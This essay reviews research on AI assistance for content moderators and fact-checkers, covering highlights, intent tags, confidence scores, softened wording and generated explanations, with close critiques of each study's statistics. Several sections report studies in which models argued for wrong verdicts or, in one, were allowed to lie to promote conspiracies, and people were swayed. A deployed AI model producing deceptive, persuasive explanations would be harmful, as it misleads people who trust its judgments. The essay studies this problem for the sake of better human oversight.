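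A highlight also shows moderators that the model flagged the post, even if the highlighted words are unhelpful. A warning icon might have improved their verdicts just as much, by making them read the post again. In the researchers' earlier tests, the model flagged a comment that read "nice" followed by a thumbs-up emoji and "88", a neo-Nazi code that the original moderator had apparently missed. A moderator who saw only a warning icon might reread the comment and still not notice anything wrong with the number, but one who knows the code would probably recognise it if it were highlighted.

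The researchers reviewed 100 disagreements between the model and moderators in the hate speech test. They sided with the model in 49 and with the moderators in 43, and lacked the context to decide the other eight. A moderator who always deferred to the model would therefore gain little, and the benefit depends on knowing when the model is right.

A more recent experiment shows that a model's findings can strongly affect what people report. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), people reviewed AI-generated video ads and marked scenes that showed the product incorrectly. With the models' findings on screen, a majority of reviewers marked 58% of the scenes. Without them, reviewers marked 26% of scenes from the same ads on average. We can't tell from these percentages whether reviewers overlooked many errors when working alone or accepted many false alarms when they had help.

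### Hints for video moderators

An earlier trial at Google gives more information about wrong advice. In *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews* (2022), Deodhar, Ma and colleagues showed professional video moderators where in a video a violation was likely and which policy it might break. The hints first appeared as a line graph along the video's timeline. A second version marked specific segments, which moderators could accept or reject. Two regular moderators and a more experienced quality control moderator reviewed each video, and the researchers treated the quality control moderator's verdict as correct.

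On a sample of ordinary videos, precision was 10% higher and recall 1% higher with the line graphs than without hints. The marked segments raised precision by another 10% and recall by 6%. These are relative changes, so a 10% rise from 70% gives 77%. The graphs also shortened reviews of violating videos by 14% for those over ten minutes long and by 20% for those over half an hour. Reviews took 3% longer with the marked segments than with the graphs, but moderators recorded 24% more violating segments per video.

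Hints probably save more time on long videos because there is more to search. In the dataset that Thomas and colleagues used for their earlier tests, half of the comments had 11 words or fewer, and a highlight can hardly help anyone read such a short comment faster.

Many of the video hints were wrong. The researchers had tuned the system so that at least 40% would be correct, and moderators accepted 35%. The similarity of these percentages is weak evidence that moderators were checking the hints, though Deodhar and colleagues took it as a sign that they were. If 40 of 100 hints are correct, a moderator who accepts 35 at random will accept, on average, 14 correct ones and 21 wrong ones. The higher precision is better evidence that moderators were not accepting hints blindly. They also kept searching on their own, since 56% of the violating segments they submitted did not overlap with any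 hint.

### Results since 2024

Google's advertising safety team wrote in *Advertiser Content Understanding via LLMs for Google Ads Safety* (2024) that it planned to show reviewers a model's summaries of advertisers and measure the effect on speed, reliability and consistency. It does not seem to have published the results. *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (Bernard, 2025) describes another Google system, in which a model vets social media posts for a feature in search results and people check its verdicts. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Google staff, warns that fluency can lead moderators to accept wrong explanations. It suggests showing counter-explanations as well, or using screens that make moderators think before they accept the model's answer.

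In the most informative later experiment from Google, crowdworkers checked facts instead of moderating posts. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked them whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate, and analysed the 280 sentences on which an AI fact-checker was least confident. Working alone, the crowdworkers were right 69.3% of the time. This rose to 73.3% when they saw the fact-checker's search results and the passages it had selected as evidence. When they also saw its reasoning and verdict, the benefit disappeared. They did better than unaided crowdworkers when the fact-checker was right, but significantly worse when it was wrong. Google's keywords partly resemble both versions, since they point to evidence in the post but also reveal the model's verdict.

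When Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same pool of crowdworkers, who by then had more practice, the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing them the fact-checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than they were alone. Professional moderators have far more practice than these crowdworkers, and Google's two-week trial was too short to show whether they would still benefit from the keywords after several months.

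## Correct highlights, random highlights and rewritten posts

Google's pilot could not separate the effect of the highlighted words from the effect of a signal to look again. A later experiment came closer by showing some crowdworkers tags on random words. In *Hate Explained*, Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) found that a model's tags raised accuracy from 67% to 79%, while random tags left it at 66%. Both kinds of tags made the crowdworkers slower.

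### How the tags were made

The experiment used two kinds of tags. An intent tag marks words that express derogation, a threat, incitement to a hate crime, a negative comparison or general animosity. A group tag marks the mention of a group, whether neutral or insulting, and gives the type of group, such as religion or disability. In "immigrants are parasites", "are parasites" would get an intent tag for derogation and "immigrants" a group tag. In "immigrants need better schools", "immigrants" would get the same group tag, but no words would get an intent tag.

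GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, first tagged a large set of posts according to written guidelines. The researchers then used these posts to train RoBERTa, a much smaller language model, to tag new posts. A third model, HateBERT, read each tagged post and estimated the probability that it was hateful. Mistakes can pass from one model to the next. If GPT-4o tags irony as an insult, RoBERTa learns to do the same and HateBERT receives a misleading tag. Carvallo and colleagues acknowledge this problem but do not report what share of the tags were right, so we know only that the tags were better than random.

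The posts came from the Implicit Hate Corpus, which contains both open and implied hate speech. Five senior moderators independently selected posts, and the researchers kept those on which at least four agreed. This makes the correct answers more trustworthy, but it also removes posts that experienced moderators disagree on, which are probably the ones where a moderator most needs help. Because the posts already had tags when the five chose them, they may also have left out some posts whose tags seemed silly.

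The researchers then hired 100 native English speakers through Clickworker, a website for short paid tasks, and each judged about 63 posts. The paper's ethics statement describes the participants as professional moderators trained in handling hate speech, but that may refer to the five who selected the posts. The 100 Clickworker participants did not perform like trained moderators. Without help, they got a third of the posts wrong, even though the senior moderators had largely agreed on them.

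### Accuracy and review time in seven settings

Each aid had a random counterpart. Highlights on random words replaced the tags, and a random number between 0 and 1 replaced HateBERT's probability, which the researchers call AI confidence. The last column of the table combines accuracy and review time.

| Setting | Accuracy | Seconds per post | Correct verdicts per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 67% | 27.0 | 1.49 |
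| Intent tags | 79% | 33.3 | 1.42 |
| Random intent tags | 66% | 38.3 | 1.03 |
| Group tags | 68% | 34.1 | 1.20 |
| Random group tags | 64% | 39.5 | 0.97 |
| Confidence score | 71% | 31.8 | 1.34 |
| Random confidence score | 67% | 33.7 | 1.19 |

Crowdworkers gave the most correct verdicts per minute without help. Intent tags made them more accurate but slower, while random intent tags added 11 seconds per post without improving accuracy.

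Correct verdicts per minute is a harsh measure, though, because a wrong verdict does more than waste time. It removes a harmless post or leaves abuse up. Over 1,000 posts, intent tags would prevent 120 mistakes and add about 105 minutes of work, or 52 seconds per mistake avoided. A platform could also improve accuracy by asking more people. If two unaided crowdworkers judged each post and a third broke ties, and if their mistakes were independent, they would be right 75% of the time and need 66 seconds per post. Crowdworkers with intent tags were more accurate and took half as long.

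The size of the gain depends on the comparison. Carvallo and colleagues report in their abstract that intent tags let people outperform the classifier by 12.9%. That is the relative increase from the classifier's 70% accuracy to the crowdworkers' 79%, a difference of nine percentage points. Compared with crowdworkers who saw no highlights, the gain is 12 points. The abstract also reports a 41% increase in perceived helpfulness "over the control group". The control here must be the random tags, because crowdworkers who saw no highlights had none to rate. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants gave intent tags an average of 3.81 and random ones 2.69, a difference of about 41%.

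The paper also gives two times for group tags, 34.12 seconds in its table (used above) and 30 seconds in its text. At 30 seconds, group tags would yield 1.36 correct verdicts per minute instead of 1.20, still fewer than with no highlights.

Carvallo and colleagues report p < .001 for both accuracy and time, but this comes from a test of all seven settings at once. It shows that some settings differed, but not which ones. The paper also leaves unclear whether each crowdworker saw every setting. If each saw only one, there were about 14 people per setting, and a few slow readers could account for a six-second difference. The 12-point gain in accuracy is harder to explain by chance. Smaller differences, such as the four points between real and random confidence scores, may well be noise.

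### Why intent tags helped and group tags didn't

An intent tag largely reveals the model's verdict, because the model tags derogation or threats mostly in posts it classifies as hateful. A group tag reveals much less, because it also appears on harmless posts about immigrants or Muslims. Crowdworkers may therefore have benefited at least as much from seeing that a post had an intent tag as from the tag's position or label.

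The classifier's results support this. HateBERT trained on the Implicit Hate Corpus without tags had an F1 score of 72.9% on other posts from the same dataset. The score rose to 79.1% with intent tags and fell to 61.1% with group tags, so only the intent tags carried information about the verdict that the model could use.

The comparison with random tags is inconclusive, because they differ from the real ones in which words they mark and presumably also in which posts have marks. A fairer control would keep every tag on its post but move it to the wrong words. In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) took a related precaution in an experiment with Korean news comments. They marked words in harmless comments too, so that participants could not spot the hateful ones by looking for marks.

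Even if much of the benefit came from the verdict, the crowdworkers did more than copy the classifier. They were right 67% of the time alone and the classifier 70%, but crowdworkers with intent tags reached 79%. They must have followed good tags and overruled at least some bad ones, unless the tags were much more accurate than the classifier that used them as input. The confidence score, which shows the model's prediction directly, raised their accuracy only to 71%.

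Participants could not tell a real confidence score from a random one. They rated the model's certainty at 3.08 with real scores and 3.12 with random ones. Anyone who followed the random scores would have been right about half the time, but accuracy stayed at 67%, so most participants seem to have paid them little attention. The low ratings for random tags suggest that participants noticed something was wrong with them. These tags slowed participants down but hardly reduced their accuracy.

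That is mildly reassuring about nonsense, but it is little evidence about tags that are wrong but plausible, since a highlight on "the" or "yesterday" is easy to dismiss. An earlier experiment by Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019), *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, included some highlights that could mislead. Crowdworkers answered questions such as whether a research abstract described a study of people over 60, or whether an Amazon review was about a book. Depending on the group, none, a third, two thirds or all of the texts had useful highlights. The rest had highlights that were irrelevant or pointed to the wrong answer. Highlighting reduced the effort of deciding but did not make people more accurate, and poor highlights could make them less accurate.

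This is nearly the reverse of what Carvallo and colleagues found. One likely reason is that the abstracts and reviews in their study had at least 625 characters, so a good highlight let people skip most of the text, whereas tags on a short post add to the reading. But length can't fully explain the difference, because similar tags saved Snapchat's professional moderators 7.4% of their review time on short posts. Those moderators already knew the policy and probably needed only a glance at the legend. A crowdworker who has just learned what "derogation" covers has to think about whether the tag fits.

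Inexperience may also explain much of the gain in accuracy. If crowdworkers got a third of the posts wrong because they were unsure what counted as hate speech, they would have learned the definition from the intent tags as they worked, whereas professional moderators have already been taught it.

### Word highlights against rewritten tweets

In *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023) compared word highlights from a saliency method with counterfactual rewrites. They recruited 287 crowdworkers in the United States, about half of them Asian, to judge 12 difficult tweets about Covid-19, and excluded four who failed attention checks. According to the paper's test statistics, 97 of the remaining 283 participants saw highlights, 93 saw rewrites and 93 saw neither.

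The researchers wrote the rewritten posts by hand. Polyjuice, a program that generates such rewrites, had turned a phrase about the "Chinese virus" into one about "a real christmas virus", and ChatGPT either refused to work with hateful text or changed too much of it. One handwritten version replaces "chinese virus" with "corona virus", and participants read that this would change the model's classification from hateful to not hateful.

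All participants, including those who got no explanation, saw the model's verdict, because they had to say whether they agreed with it. They could agree that the tweet was anti-Asian hate related to Covid-19, call it hateful in some other way, or call it not hateful. The experiment could therefore measure what an explanation adds once people know the verdict, which Google's pilot and the one with intent tags could not.

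Neither kind of explanation seems to add much accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues set out to report only statistically significant differences, and they report none between either kind and no explanation. With groups of this size, a 12-point gain like the one from intent tags would have been obvious. This isn't a direct test, because the tweets and the highlights were different, but it fits the idea that much of the benefit of intent tags came from revealing the verdict.

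The researchers report that highlights led to more accurate verdicts than rewrites (p = .022), but the numbers in the paper's preprint do not support this. Average accuracy was 47.59% with highlights and 46.51% with rewrites, with standard deviations of about 10 and 11 points. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between the two averages divided by their standard deviation, or 1.08 / 10.6 = 0.10. The preprint gives 0.34, which would require a difference of about 3.6 points.

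The averages are probably right and the test is probably wrong. If 97 people judged 12 tweets each, they gave 1,164 verdicts, and 554 correct ones make 47.59%. For the 93 people with rewrites, 519 correct verdicts out of 1,116 make 46.51%. In groups of this size, only about one in nine percentages with two decimals corresponds to a whole number of verdicts, so two wrong averages would be unlikely to both match. With those averages, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about half the time. The other effect sizes in the preprint agree with their averages, so the problem seems to affect only accuracy. The abstract of the published version repeats that highlights "generally perform better" but gives no figures.

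Participants were right less than half the time. The tweets were hard to classify, and it was easy to confuse anti-Asian hate with other hate. Participants also took longer with either explanation than without one. Nguyen and colleagues call this obvious, since there is more to read, but explanations did not slow down the professional moderators at Snapchat.

### Discomfort among Asian and other participants

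At the end of the survey, participants rated how strongly they felt six negative emotions, such as sadness, fear and anger. The average discomfort score was 3.42 without an explanation and 1.70 with highlights, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation (p = .033). With rewrites it was about 2.9.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that highlights let people look at the few most hateful words without reading the whole sentence. A reader who does this will miss a word like "disgusting" at the end that shows the writer is condemning a quoted insult. However, participants with highlights took longer than those without, which suggests they were not skipping text.

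Participants who saw rewritten tweets agreed more with three statements that the researchers regarded as implicitly anti-Asian (p = .023). Some rewritten tweets were still insulting. One rewrite removed only the hashtag "#ChineseVirus" from a tweet that called Chinese people cowards, and participants then read that the model would no longer classify it as hateful. They may have concluded that the rest was acceptable. The measure is crude, though, because one of the statements was that the Chinese Communist Party spies on innocent people with CCTV, and someone could agree with that without being prejudiced against Asians.

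Among participants who saw rewrites, Asian participants reported more discomfort than the others (an average of 4.11 compared with 1.74, p = .045). They also finished the task faster, in 257 seconds compared with 349 (p = .012), or about 21 seconds per tweet compared with 29. Nguyen and colleagues think that Asian participants recognised anti-Asian hate more quickly because many had encountered it before. They warn that a platform could save money by sending such posts to moderators from the targeted group, who would then bear more of the distress.

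The two groups did not differ significantly in discomfort on the other two screens. This is limited evidence against rewrites, because a gap of about the same size could be just significant on one screen and not quite significant on another. In a more direct comparison, Asian participants reported more discomfort with rewrites than with highlights (p = .035).

None of these results is strong on its own. Three screens and five measures gave 15 comparisons, not counting those by ethnicity, and on average 0.75 of the 15 would be significant by chance at the .05 threshold. A common correction divides that threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives .0033, and none of the reported p-values is close to that. The finding that highlights reduce discomfort is worth testing again with people who read abuse for a living.

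### Hiding or softening the abuse

A tool that points out the worst words in a post could make the work easier or more unpleasant. Park and colleagues tested software that does the opposite, hiding or softening those words. Their 80 participants in South Korea were mostly in their twenties, and 11 had moderated an online community. Each judged 100 news comments, half of them hateful, for a fictional news site.

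The control group saw the target of each comment highlighted in grey and the offensive words underlined, much like a structured explanation without a legend. For a second group, a grey box hid the target. For a third group, GPT-4o had replaced the offensive words with milder ones, such as "embarrassing moment" for "downfall". A fourth group saw both changes and could click to reveal the original words.

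| Group | Mood before → after | Fatigue before → after | Recall | Accuracy | Minutes per 100 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights only | 12.0 → 2.0 | 2.6 → 9.1 | 62% | 79% | 18.1 |
| Hidden targets | 10.7 → 2.7 | 2.3 → 6.2 | 54% | 75% | 18.1 |
| Softened words | 10.4 → 0.2 | 2.8 → 8.4 | 67% | 80% | 26.1 |
| Both, with originals on click | 10.4 → −0.3 | 3.8 → 10.5 | 71% | 79% | 25.2 |

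In all four groups, mood (scored from −24 to 24, where higher is better) fell sharply within about half an hour of reading, and fatigue rose. Neither measure differed significantly between the groups after the task. The only clear differences were in time and in how hateful the comments seemed. Both groups with softened words took about 40% longer. On a scale from 1 to 5, the control group rated the hateful comments 3.94 on average, and the other groups' averages were between 3.56 and 3.66.

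Participants' opinions of the tool were much more positive. Three quarters of those who saw softened words agreed that the feature protected their well-being, yet their mood fell by ten points, the same as in the control group. In interviews, participants described a buffer that gave them time to prepare or kept hateful opinions at a distance. They may have noticed a benefit that a mood questionnaire doesn't capture, or they may have been giving the tool credit for what it was meant to do. With 20 people per group, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect, and a single session can't show how months of this work affect someone.

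Park and colleagues also mention that recall was slightly higher in the group that could reveal the originals (71%) than in the control group (62%). The difference was not significant, and the group with higher recall also deleted more harmless comments. Half the comments were hateful, so accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless comments that participants kept. With 79% accuracy and 62% recall, the control group must have kept about 96% of the harmless comments, while the group with 71% recall kept about 87%. Each person in that group therefore caught roughly four or five more hateful comments and deleted four or five more harmless ones. The tool seems to have made people stricter without making them better at telling hateful comments from harmless ones.

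Because every group saw some kind of marking, the experiment can't show whether highlights themselves affect distress. In earlier studies that Park and colleagues review, blurring or greying out images reduced moderators' distress. But images can shock at first sight, while the harm in a hateful comment comes from its meaning, which moderators have to understand to judge it. Software may therefore be able to hide little of what distresses them.

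For people who moderate content every day, the interface may matter less than their working conditions. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, surveyed 166 content moderators in several countries and followed a smaller sample in the United States. They concluded that the risk to mental health depends on the workplace and how moderators respond to distressing material, as well as how much of it they see. Their recommendations include limits on daily exposure, a supportive team and interface features that reduce intrusive memories. Whether faster reviews help limit daily exposure depends on the employer, because a moderator who needs 7.4% less time per post could either stop earlier or read 8% more abuse in the same shift.

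## Explanations that argue for the wrong verdict

A fluent argument for the wrong verdict is harder to dismiss than random tags. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) found that crowdworkers rated harmless tweets about half a point more hateful, on a scale from 1 to 5, when shown an argument that the tweets were hateful, written by GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. They also reported that GPT-3's explanations made people misclassify roughly 20% of tweets, but that figure includes ordinary disagreement between people, so the explanations don't account for all of it.

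### Arguments for both verdicts on 100 tweets

The tweets came from HateXplain, a dataset in which three annotators had labelled each post. Wang and colleagues picked 25 tweets that all three had called hateful, 25 that all three had called normal, and 50 on which the annotators had split two to one, half of them each way. The majority label counted as correct. GPT-3 then wrote explanations in response to three prompts:

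- The direct prompt asked GPT-3 to explain why the tweet was hateful, or why it was not.
- The step-by-step prompt asked the same question but started the answer with "Let's think step-by-step", which usually produced a longer argument.
- The context prompt asked only for the context of the tweet and did not mention a verdict.

With the first two prompts, GPT-3 argued for both verdicts on every tweet, so half of these arguments were for the wrong one.

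The experiment had three rounds. In the first, participants rated tweets without an explanation. In the second, they saw an argument for one verdict. In the third, they saw either both arguments side by side or the description of the context. This made eight versions of each of the 100 tweets, and three people rated each version, for a total of 2,400 ratings. The 2,400 participants, all crowdworkers in the United States, rated one tweet each. Unlike a moderator who used the tool every day, they had no chance to find out that the explanations were often wrong.

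One of the tweets begins "maybe ban the nazis before u wanna worry about me tweeting". In its direct argument that the tweet was hateful, GPT-3 wrote that the tweet played down Nazi ideology and implied that people worried about Nazis were overreacting. That is nearly the opposite of the tweet's meaning. The argument for the other verdict was that the writer simply wanted Nazis banned first. Three people who saw no explanation rated the tweet 2, 2 and 4. The ratings were 4, 1 and 4 from people shown the argument that it was hateful, and 2, 1 and 1 from people shown the argument that it was not.

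In its explanation, GPT-3 wrote that the tweet referred to a recent controversy about Twitter banning users. This was a guess, since GPT-3 had only the tweet, but participants rated the explanation 4.0 out of 5 for informativeness.

### Changes in the hatefulness ratings

The table shows the average ratings. The last column is the rating of hateful tweets minus that of non-hateful ones, so a higher number means participants were better at telling them apart.

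| Explanation | Hateful tweets | Non-hateful tweets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.96 | 3.16 | 0.80 |
| Direct, right verdict | 3.94 | 2.73 | 1.21 |
| Direct, wrong verdict | 3.57 | 3.64 | −0.07 |
| Step by step, right verdict | 4.39 | 2.69 | 1.70 |
| Step by step, wrong verdict | 3.81 | 3.25 | 0.56 |
| Both direct arguments | 3.97 | 3.14 | 0.83 |
| Both step-by-step arguments | 4.11 | 3.13 | 0.98 |
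| Context | 4.05 | 2.82 | 1.23 |

Direct arguments for the wrong verdict raised the rating of non-hateful tweets from 3.16 to 3.64 and lowered that of hateful tweets from 3.96 to 3.57. This eliminated the difference in ratings between the two groups.

The step-by-step arguments increased the difference more when they were right and reduced it less when they were wrong. Neither of the changes they caused when arguing for the wrong verdict was statistically significant. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 could defend a hateful tweet at length only with convoluted reasons, and that participants saw through them. If so, longer arguments may make a model's mistakes easier to spot. But the comparison involves only one old model, and the extra text takes time to read.

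Participants' ratings of how persuasive each explanation was did not match its effect. They gave direct arguments that hateful tweets were harmless only 2.33 out of 5, yet the tweets' hatefulness rating fell by 0.39. The step-by-step versions scored higher, at 2.79, but the hatefulness rating fell by only 0.15. A platform that asks its moderators whether they find an explanation convincing may therefore not learn whether it influences them.

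### Testing the 20% figure

Wang and colleagues treated ratings of 1 and 2 as "non-hateful" and ratings of 4 and 5 as "hateful". They counted a tweet as misclassified if the majority of the three people who saw an explanation disagreed with the majority of the three who saw none.

The study therefore judged misclassification against the verdict of three other crowdworkers, not the tweet's original label. If the first three people misjudged a tweet and an explanation helped the next three get it right, the correct verdict would still count as a misclassification. The tweet about banning Nazis changed from non-hateful to hateful because two of three people gave it a 4, up from one of three, which could easily have happened without an explanation.

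We can estimate how often it would. Suppose a share p of all crowdworkers would call a certain tweet hateful. The probability that at least two out of three do so is

M = 3p² − 2p³

and the probability that two separate groups of three reach different verdicts is 2M(1 − M).

| Share who would call the tweet hateful | Majority of three says "hateful" | Two groups of three disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 1% |
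| 90% | 97% | 5% |
| 80% | 90% | 19% |
| 67% | 74% | 38% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

The original annotators had disagreed on half of the 100 tweets. If two thirds of crowdworkers would agree on each of those tweets and 90% on each of the others, two groups without any explanation would disagree on about 22% of all the tweets. If 80% and 95% would agree, the groups would disagree on about 10%. Ordinary disagreement could therefore account for between half and all of the 20%. The higher estimate may be closer, because participants without an explanation rated the supposedly non-hateful tweets 3.16 on average, slightly on the hateful side of the scale.

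Two other results in the paper also suggest that the count is very noisy. Showing both direct arguments hardly changed the average ratings, but Wang and colleagues still counted many misclassifications. With context explanations, many hateful tweets switched to non-hateful, even though the average rating of hateful tweets rose slightly. Explanations could have raised the ratings of some tweets and lowered others, but random differences between groups of three would produce the same pattern.

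The average ratings are much better evidence that wrong arguments influence people. Each average in the table comes from about 150 people, and chance would rarely produce changes as large as those from the direct arguments for the wrong verdict (p ≤ .01). A rise of 0.48 could mean that about one person in four gave a 4 instead of a 2, or that about half of them moved up by one point. The researchers could have estimated how many verdicts the explanations changed by showing the tweets without explanations to another 300 people and counting how often the two unaided groups disagreed.

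### Both arguments side by side

Wang and colleagues recommend showing both arguments, since this hardly changed the average ratings and the step-by-step pairs led to the fewest misclassifications. But showing both direct arguments removed the benefit of the right one along with the harm of the wrong one. People who saw both were no better at telling hateful tweets from harmless ones than people who saw no argument (a difference of 0.83 compared with 0.80).

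The step-by-step pairs seem slightly better, at 0.98, but they averaged 173 words, compared with 75 for the direct pairs. On a phone, some didn't fit on one screen, and 69 of the 300 people who received them rated the tweet without scrolling to the end. The argument that the tweet was hateful came first, so some of those 69 may have read only that side. The length would also be a problem for professional moderators. At 240 words per minute, 173 words take 43 seconds to read, more than twice as long as Snapchat's moderators spent on a whole post.

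When Wang and colleagues left out these 69 people, the number of misclassified tweets fell further, which they take as a sign that reading both sides helps. But the number may have fallen partly because there were fewer ratings. If the 69 were spread randomly over the tweets, only about 46 tweets would still have had all three ratings. If a tweet had only two raters left and they disagreed, it had no majority that could differ from the first group's.

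### The verdict or the argument

GPT-3's direct arguments began by stating whether the tweet was hateful, so participants saw a verdict as well as the reasons for it. No group saw only the verdict, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the explanation itself, as with the intent tags in Carvallo and colleagues' experiment.

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether an AI's verdict sways people more when it comes with a reason. They asked 1,192 crowdworkers in the United States to rate 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Participants then saw feedback from GPT-3, which was wrong about half the time, and could change their rating. Some saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw a reason.

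Wrong feedback without a reason increased belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a reason increased it by another 0.32. For true headlines, belief fell by 1.72 points without a reason and by another 0.72 with one. In both cases, the verdict alone accounted for about 70% of the total change. If hate speech works the same way, most of the effect that Wang and colleagues measured came from telling people that the tweet was hateful, and a platform that dropped the explanations but kept showing the model's verdict would avoid only a small part of the harm.

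The reasons might matter even less in practice, because Danry and colleagues selected the best of GPT-3's explanations. Participants were less likely to believe a false headline when the reason didn't logically support the verdict (p = .02), so they paid some attention to the argument.

(The trivia statements are less reliable. In one of the paper's examples, the correct answer is supposedly that an aircraft's black box is black, and the "deceptive" explanation is that it is painted bright orange. Flight recorders really are orange. The figures above are for headlines only.)

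### Convincing mistakes in fact-checking

Fact-checking experiments also show how wrong explanations affect accuracy and time. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave 80 crowdworkers 20 claims each, half of them true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool readers. GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, wrote the explanations using ten Wikipedia passages and gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

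Participants were 59% accurate without help, 74% accurate with ChatGPT's explanations, and 73% accurate with the Wikipedia passages alone. They took 1.01 minutes per claim with the explanations and 2.53 minutes with the passages. The explanations were clearly better on average, but the results look different when we separate the claims ChatGPT got right from those it got wrong.

| What participants saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
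|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

Participants followed wrong explanations 65% of the time, but people without help got 51% of the same claims wrong, so over-reliance on the explanations seems to have caused only the other 14 percentage points. That estimate is uncertain because each group had only 16 people and each person saw just four or five wrong explanations. Si and colleagues call the fall in accuracy from 49% to 35% significant, but their p-values appear to be one-sided, meaning they test for a change in only one direction. A two-sided test using the paper's averages and standard deviations gives a p-value of about .10.

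Participants spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on those with right ones, so they do not seem to have become suspicious and slowed down. Some wrote that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted ChatGPT. Others found it convincing because it quoted from the passages, even where the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. When participants rejected a wrong explanation, it was most often because the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected the claim that Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then gave places of death and burial that confirmed it.

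Showing both sides also involved a trade-off. It raised accuracy from 35% to 56% where the single explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where that explanation was right. Since ChatGPT was right on 78% of claims, overall accuracy works out at about 69%, lower than with a single explanation.

Adding the passages to the explanation didn't solve the problem either. Participants took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than with the passages alone, so they presumably read them. They were still right on only 43% of the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, and the difference from 35% could be due to chance.

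### Newer models

In a more recent experiment, people were better at resisting wrong advice. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 crowdworkers to assess eight claims with help from Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model that was wrong on half of them. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and the model's certainty as a percentage. Everyone could open two source documents with a click. For each claim, they chose between using the model's verdict and doing more research.

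Participants relied on wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time when they saw an explanation of the verdict, 32.1% when they saw an explanation of its certainty and 35.5% when they saw neither. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not lead to over-reliance when people can easily check the evidence. But with about 70 people per group and four wrong verdicts per person, the difference between 39.5% and 35.5% has a margin of error of at least eight points, so explanations could still have increased over-reliance by about ten points.

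Explanations also made people check less. In the group without explanations, 83% of participants opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. Participants had up to five minutes per claim and took about half an hour for the whole study, but a moderator who reviews a post in 18 seconds can't read two documents first. Rejecting the model's verdict was also easy in this experiment, because participants only had to ask for more research rather than decide whether the claim was true.

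*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, which tested persuasion in conversations instead of written explanations. In it, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with one of several frontier models. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. Models could substantially raise or lower belief, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants trusted AI more after a model had argued for the theory than after one had argued against it.

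Still, arguments against a false theory caused more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections reversed the effect of arguments for it. Moderators rarely get such a correction, because they have moved on to the next post by the time anyone finds the mistake. But a model that explains its verdict is not normally instructed to deceive, and a short explanation is probably less persuasive than a conversation.

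In hate speech detection, *Explain the Flag* (2026) hints at what newer models' mistakes look like. Its 18 annotators rated explanations from a system that used either Claude or Llama models. They gave lower scores to the content of explanations when the system had classified the text wrongly, but those explanations could still be fluent. Some explanations also exaggerated how toxic a text was. The annotators could recognise weak reasoning, but they had worked on the dataset and were grading without time pressure. The study did not test whether the explanations would have changed their verdicts.

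### Crowdworkers and journalists

Most of these participants had no training in the task. *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024) compared 406 crowdworkers with 27 journalists. Each participant read eight news articles and rated their truthfulness, then saw a rating they believed came from an AI system and could revise their own. The researchers had prepared the ratings and explanations themselves. Some participants saw only the rating, some also saw highlights and a readability score, and some saw a free-text explanation written by people.

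Two of the eight ratings were deliberately wrong, so the simulated system was 75% accurate. With its help, crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 73% to 82%, while journalists' barely changed, from 88% to 89%. The difference between journalists and crowdworkers who saw free-text explanations was not statistically significant, but at most ten journalists saw each version, so the study could have missed a fairly large difference. The paper doesn't report how long participants took.

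To measure how much the ratings influenced people, Schmitt and colleagues calculated how far each participant moved towards the system:

influence = (revised rating − first rating) ÷ (system's rating − first rating)

If a journalist first rates an article 80% truthful, the system rates it 20%, and the journalist then changes their rating to 50%, the influence is (50 − 80) ÷ (20 − 80) = 0.5. Values below 0 count as 0, and values above 1 count as 1.

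Both groups moved less towards the wrong ratings than towards the right ones, and journalists moved less towards the wrong ones than crowdworkers did. This is the best evidence here that expertise helps protect people from wrong ratings. But both groups still became less accurate on the two articles with wrong ratings after seeing those ratings. The journalists' nearly unchanged average may therefore combine two opposite effects. For example, if they gained three points on the six articles with correct ratings and lost five on the other two, their overall accuracy would rise by the one point observed.

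Schmitt and colleagues also chose those two articles to be easy, one clearly true and one clearly fake, so that participants had a good chance of noticing the mistake. Professionals might be more vulnerable to a wrong explanation of a borderline case, which is the kind that reaches a moderator. Participants also had to commit to a rating before they saw the system's, which probably helped them notice the mistake. Moderators who see an explanation next to the post have no first impression to compare it with.

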